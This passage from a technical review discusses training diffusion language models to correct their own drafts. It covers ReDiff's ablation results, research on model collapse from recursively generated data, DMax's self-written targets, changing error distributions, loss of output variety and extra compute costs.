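| LLaDA-V, no further training | 65.5 | 63.4 | 44.5 |
| Blanks only, on the same datasets | 74.5 | 69.2 | 46.4 |
| Synthetic stage only | 71.3 | 71.7 | not reported |
| Draft stage only | 73.0 | 73.5 | not reported |
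| Both stages | 76.7 | 75.9 | 67.4 |

When generating one token per pass, most of the improvement came from the extra data, since a model trained on blanks alone scored within about two points of ReDiff. At eight tokens per pass, ReDiff scored 21 points higher.

The draft stage used about 10,000 examples and scored higher than the synthetic stage, which used 260,000. However, o4-mini contributes its own knowledge of what the image shows, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the source of the errors. It also does not isolate the benefit of using a target that fits the draft, which would require training a version on the same drafts with the original captions as targets.

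In addition to the reference captions, each round requires the model to generate about 10,000 complete captions and the expert, a stronger model, to correct each one. A second round brought no further gain, with scores of 76.1 and 75.0 at one and four tokens per pass. Developers of the most capable models may have no stronger model to use as the expert.

### Generated inputs and generated targets

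Training on a model's own output raises concerns about model collapse, in which models gradually get worse as they learn from text written by earlier models. The risk depends on whether the output serves as the training target or the input. A model trained to produce the output learns to reproduce its mistakes, whereas a model that receives it as input can learn to remove them, with real text as the target.

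*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies generated targets and distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare kinds of content, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Sampling alone can cause both. An expression that occurs once in a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 sentences. If the next model trains only on a sample without the expression, it can't learn to produce it, and neither can later models trained only on its output. Each new sample can also omit other expressions, so the losses accumulate.

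In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it continue passages from that text, and trained the next generation on the continuations. After several generations, the models predicted real text less well. They produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, and some that the original model would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

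Later work found that keeping the original data matters more than avoiding generated data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the error on test stories rose. When they added the output to the original stories and all earlier output, the error stayed the same or fell. Dataset size does not explain the difference, because equally large datasets of purely generated stories still raised the error, though more slowly.

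They also proved a version of this result for linear regression. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, the test error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the contribution of generation $i$ to the error shrinks like $1/i^2$, and the sum $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ never exceeds 1.65.

In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises other studies in which accumulating too much generated data led to worse models than using real data alone, while a small share of generated data avoided collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) discusses another remedy, adding new real data in every round.

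Methods that train on self-generated errors differ in how close they come to this situation.

| Training | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Real web text with some of its own predictions | The original web text |
| ProSeCo on LLaDA | Its own draft | An answer by GPT-OSS, another model |
| ReDiff, draft stage | Its own draft | The draft as corrected by o4-mini |
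| DMax | Its own draft | An answer that the model wrote before training |
| Model-collapse experiments | Text by the previous generation | The continuation of that text |

DMax most closely resembles the collapse experiments, because both its inputs and its targets come from the model. Chen and colleagues took questions from public datasets and had LLaDA2.0-mini answer them at a high confidence threshold of 0.95. They discarded answers that were unfinished after 2,048 tokens, but don't describe checking whether the rest were correct. The model therefore probably learned to restore some of its own wrong answers.

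Chen and colleagues generated the targets for DMax only once, before training, so errors could not build up over generations. Accuracy shows no sign of collapse. At slower settings, DMax scored between 0.7 and 3.0 points higher than the original model on all six benchmarks. Self-written targets may even reduce the wrong-target problem, since a model's draft is more likely to agree with its own answer than with someone else's. But Chen and colleagues did not measure how varied the answers were or train a version with human-written targets. They also did not test mixing in real data, the standard safeguard against collapse, in DMax.

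### Errors that change or run out

As a model improves, its drafts contain fewer mistakes to learn from. In SCOPE's drafts, 5% of the guesses are wrong at an ordinary temperature. At that rate, a model that fills 50 blanks makes two or three errors, and most of the computation goes into confirming correct tokens. Raising the temperature adds errors, but it made little difference when Yu and colleagues tested it with D3IM, so a shortage of errors was probably not yet a serious limit.

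The model's remaining mistakes also change during training, so stored drafts may no longer match them. Kumar and colleagues found this problem in models trained to correct whole answers. ProSeCo and DMax guard against it by generating new drafts throughout training. Neither paper compares this approach with using drafts stored at the start, so its benefit for denoisers is untested.

BackPlay avoids the problem by freezing its generator. Liu and colleagues compare this with joint training, but the comparison does not isolate the benefit, because joint training changes both the errors the detector is trained on and how well the generator writes. Freezing is possible only with a separate detector, since a model trained to edit has to change as it learns.

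### Mistakes that one-step drafts miss

Training on one-step drafts gives a model little practice correcting groups of wrong tokens that support one another. DMax's accuracy dropped when it filled a whole block at once and then revised it as ordinary tokens, and Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to such groups. SCOPE shows that training on one-step drafts can carry over to generation with 64 passes, but Yu and colleagues have no theory of why it does.

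Drafting several times in a row is the most direct safeguard. When researchers tested it alone, it improved video generation but not SUNDAE's translations or Sudoku results. BackPlay's look-back errors and ReDiff's drafts from complete generation runs are alternatives, but neither has a matched comparison with one-step drafts.

Random errors can cover some of the mistakes missing from the model's own drafts. Yao includes 5% random tokens but does not test their effect separately. ReDiff gives somewhat better evidence, since adding the synthetic stage to the draft stage raised caption quality by almost four points at one token per pass. But the synthetic stage also added 260,000 training examples, so the wider range of errors may not explain the whole gain.

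Even with better drafts, revising tokens would not fix every kind of mistake. Yu and colleagues point out that it can correct a unit, a digit or an operator but cannot reorganise a solution that takes the wrong approach.

### Loss of variety

Repeated correction can make a model's writing more uniform, because each pass tends to replace unusual words with likely ones. The entropy of ProSeCo's text fell below that of real text as the number of passes increased. When Schiff and colleagues raised the number of passes from 512 to 1,024, the text became more predictable but less like human writing. Generative perplexity improved from 13.2 to 10.9, while the average MAUVE score across four random seeds fell from 0.622 to 0.592.

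It is unclear how much of this loss of variety comes from the training. ProSeCo favours the most likely token both when drafting and when correcting, and sampling this way would reduce variety in many models. Training a model on its own errors can also increase variety, as it did for the 14-queens solutions of Drozdova and colleagues' model.

As a safeguard, ProSeCo changes at most 100 tokens per correction step, but Schiff and colleagues report no scores without this limit. Sampling the draft tokens instead of always taking the most likely ones would expose the editor to more varied errors. No one has separately tested how this sampling affects the variety of finished text.

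### Extra computation and side effects

Training on self-generated errors increases computation by amounts ranging from a factor of about 1.43 per step in the Sudoku method of Drozdova and colleagues to a second training pass in ProSeCo. BackPlay saves computation by calculating no gradients for the generator.

A developer can also keep the training short. SCOPE takes 20 minutes on one GPU, whereas Schiff and colleagues used 256 newer GPUs to fine-tune LLaDA with ProSeCo. Unlike ProSeCo, SCOPE lowered accuracy on code when the sampler made no revisions, but the short training may not be the cause.

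The usual protection against such side effects is to continue ordinary training on blanks alongside training on drafts. Every major method does this in some form, but the published tests do not isolate its effect. Yu and colleagues, for example, trained one version entirely on blanks but none entirely on drafts. Ordinary training in half of SCOPE's steps did not prevent its loss on code. Freezing the generator, as BackPlay does, gives stronger protection.
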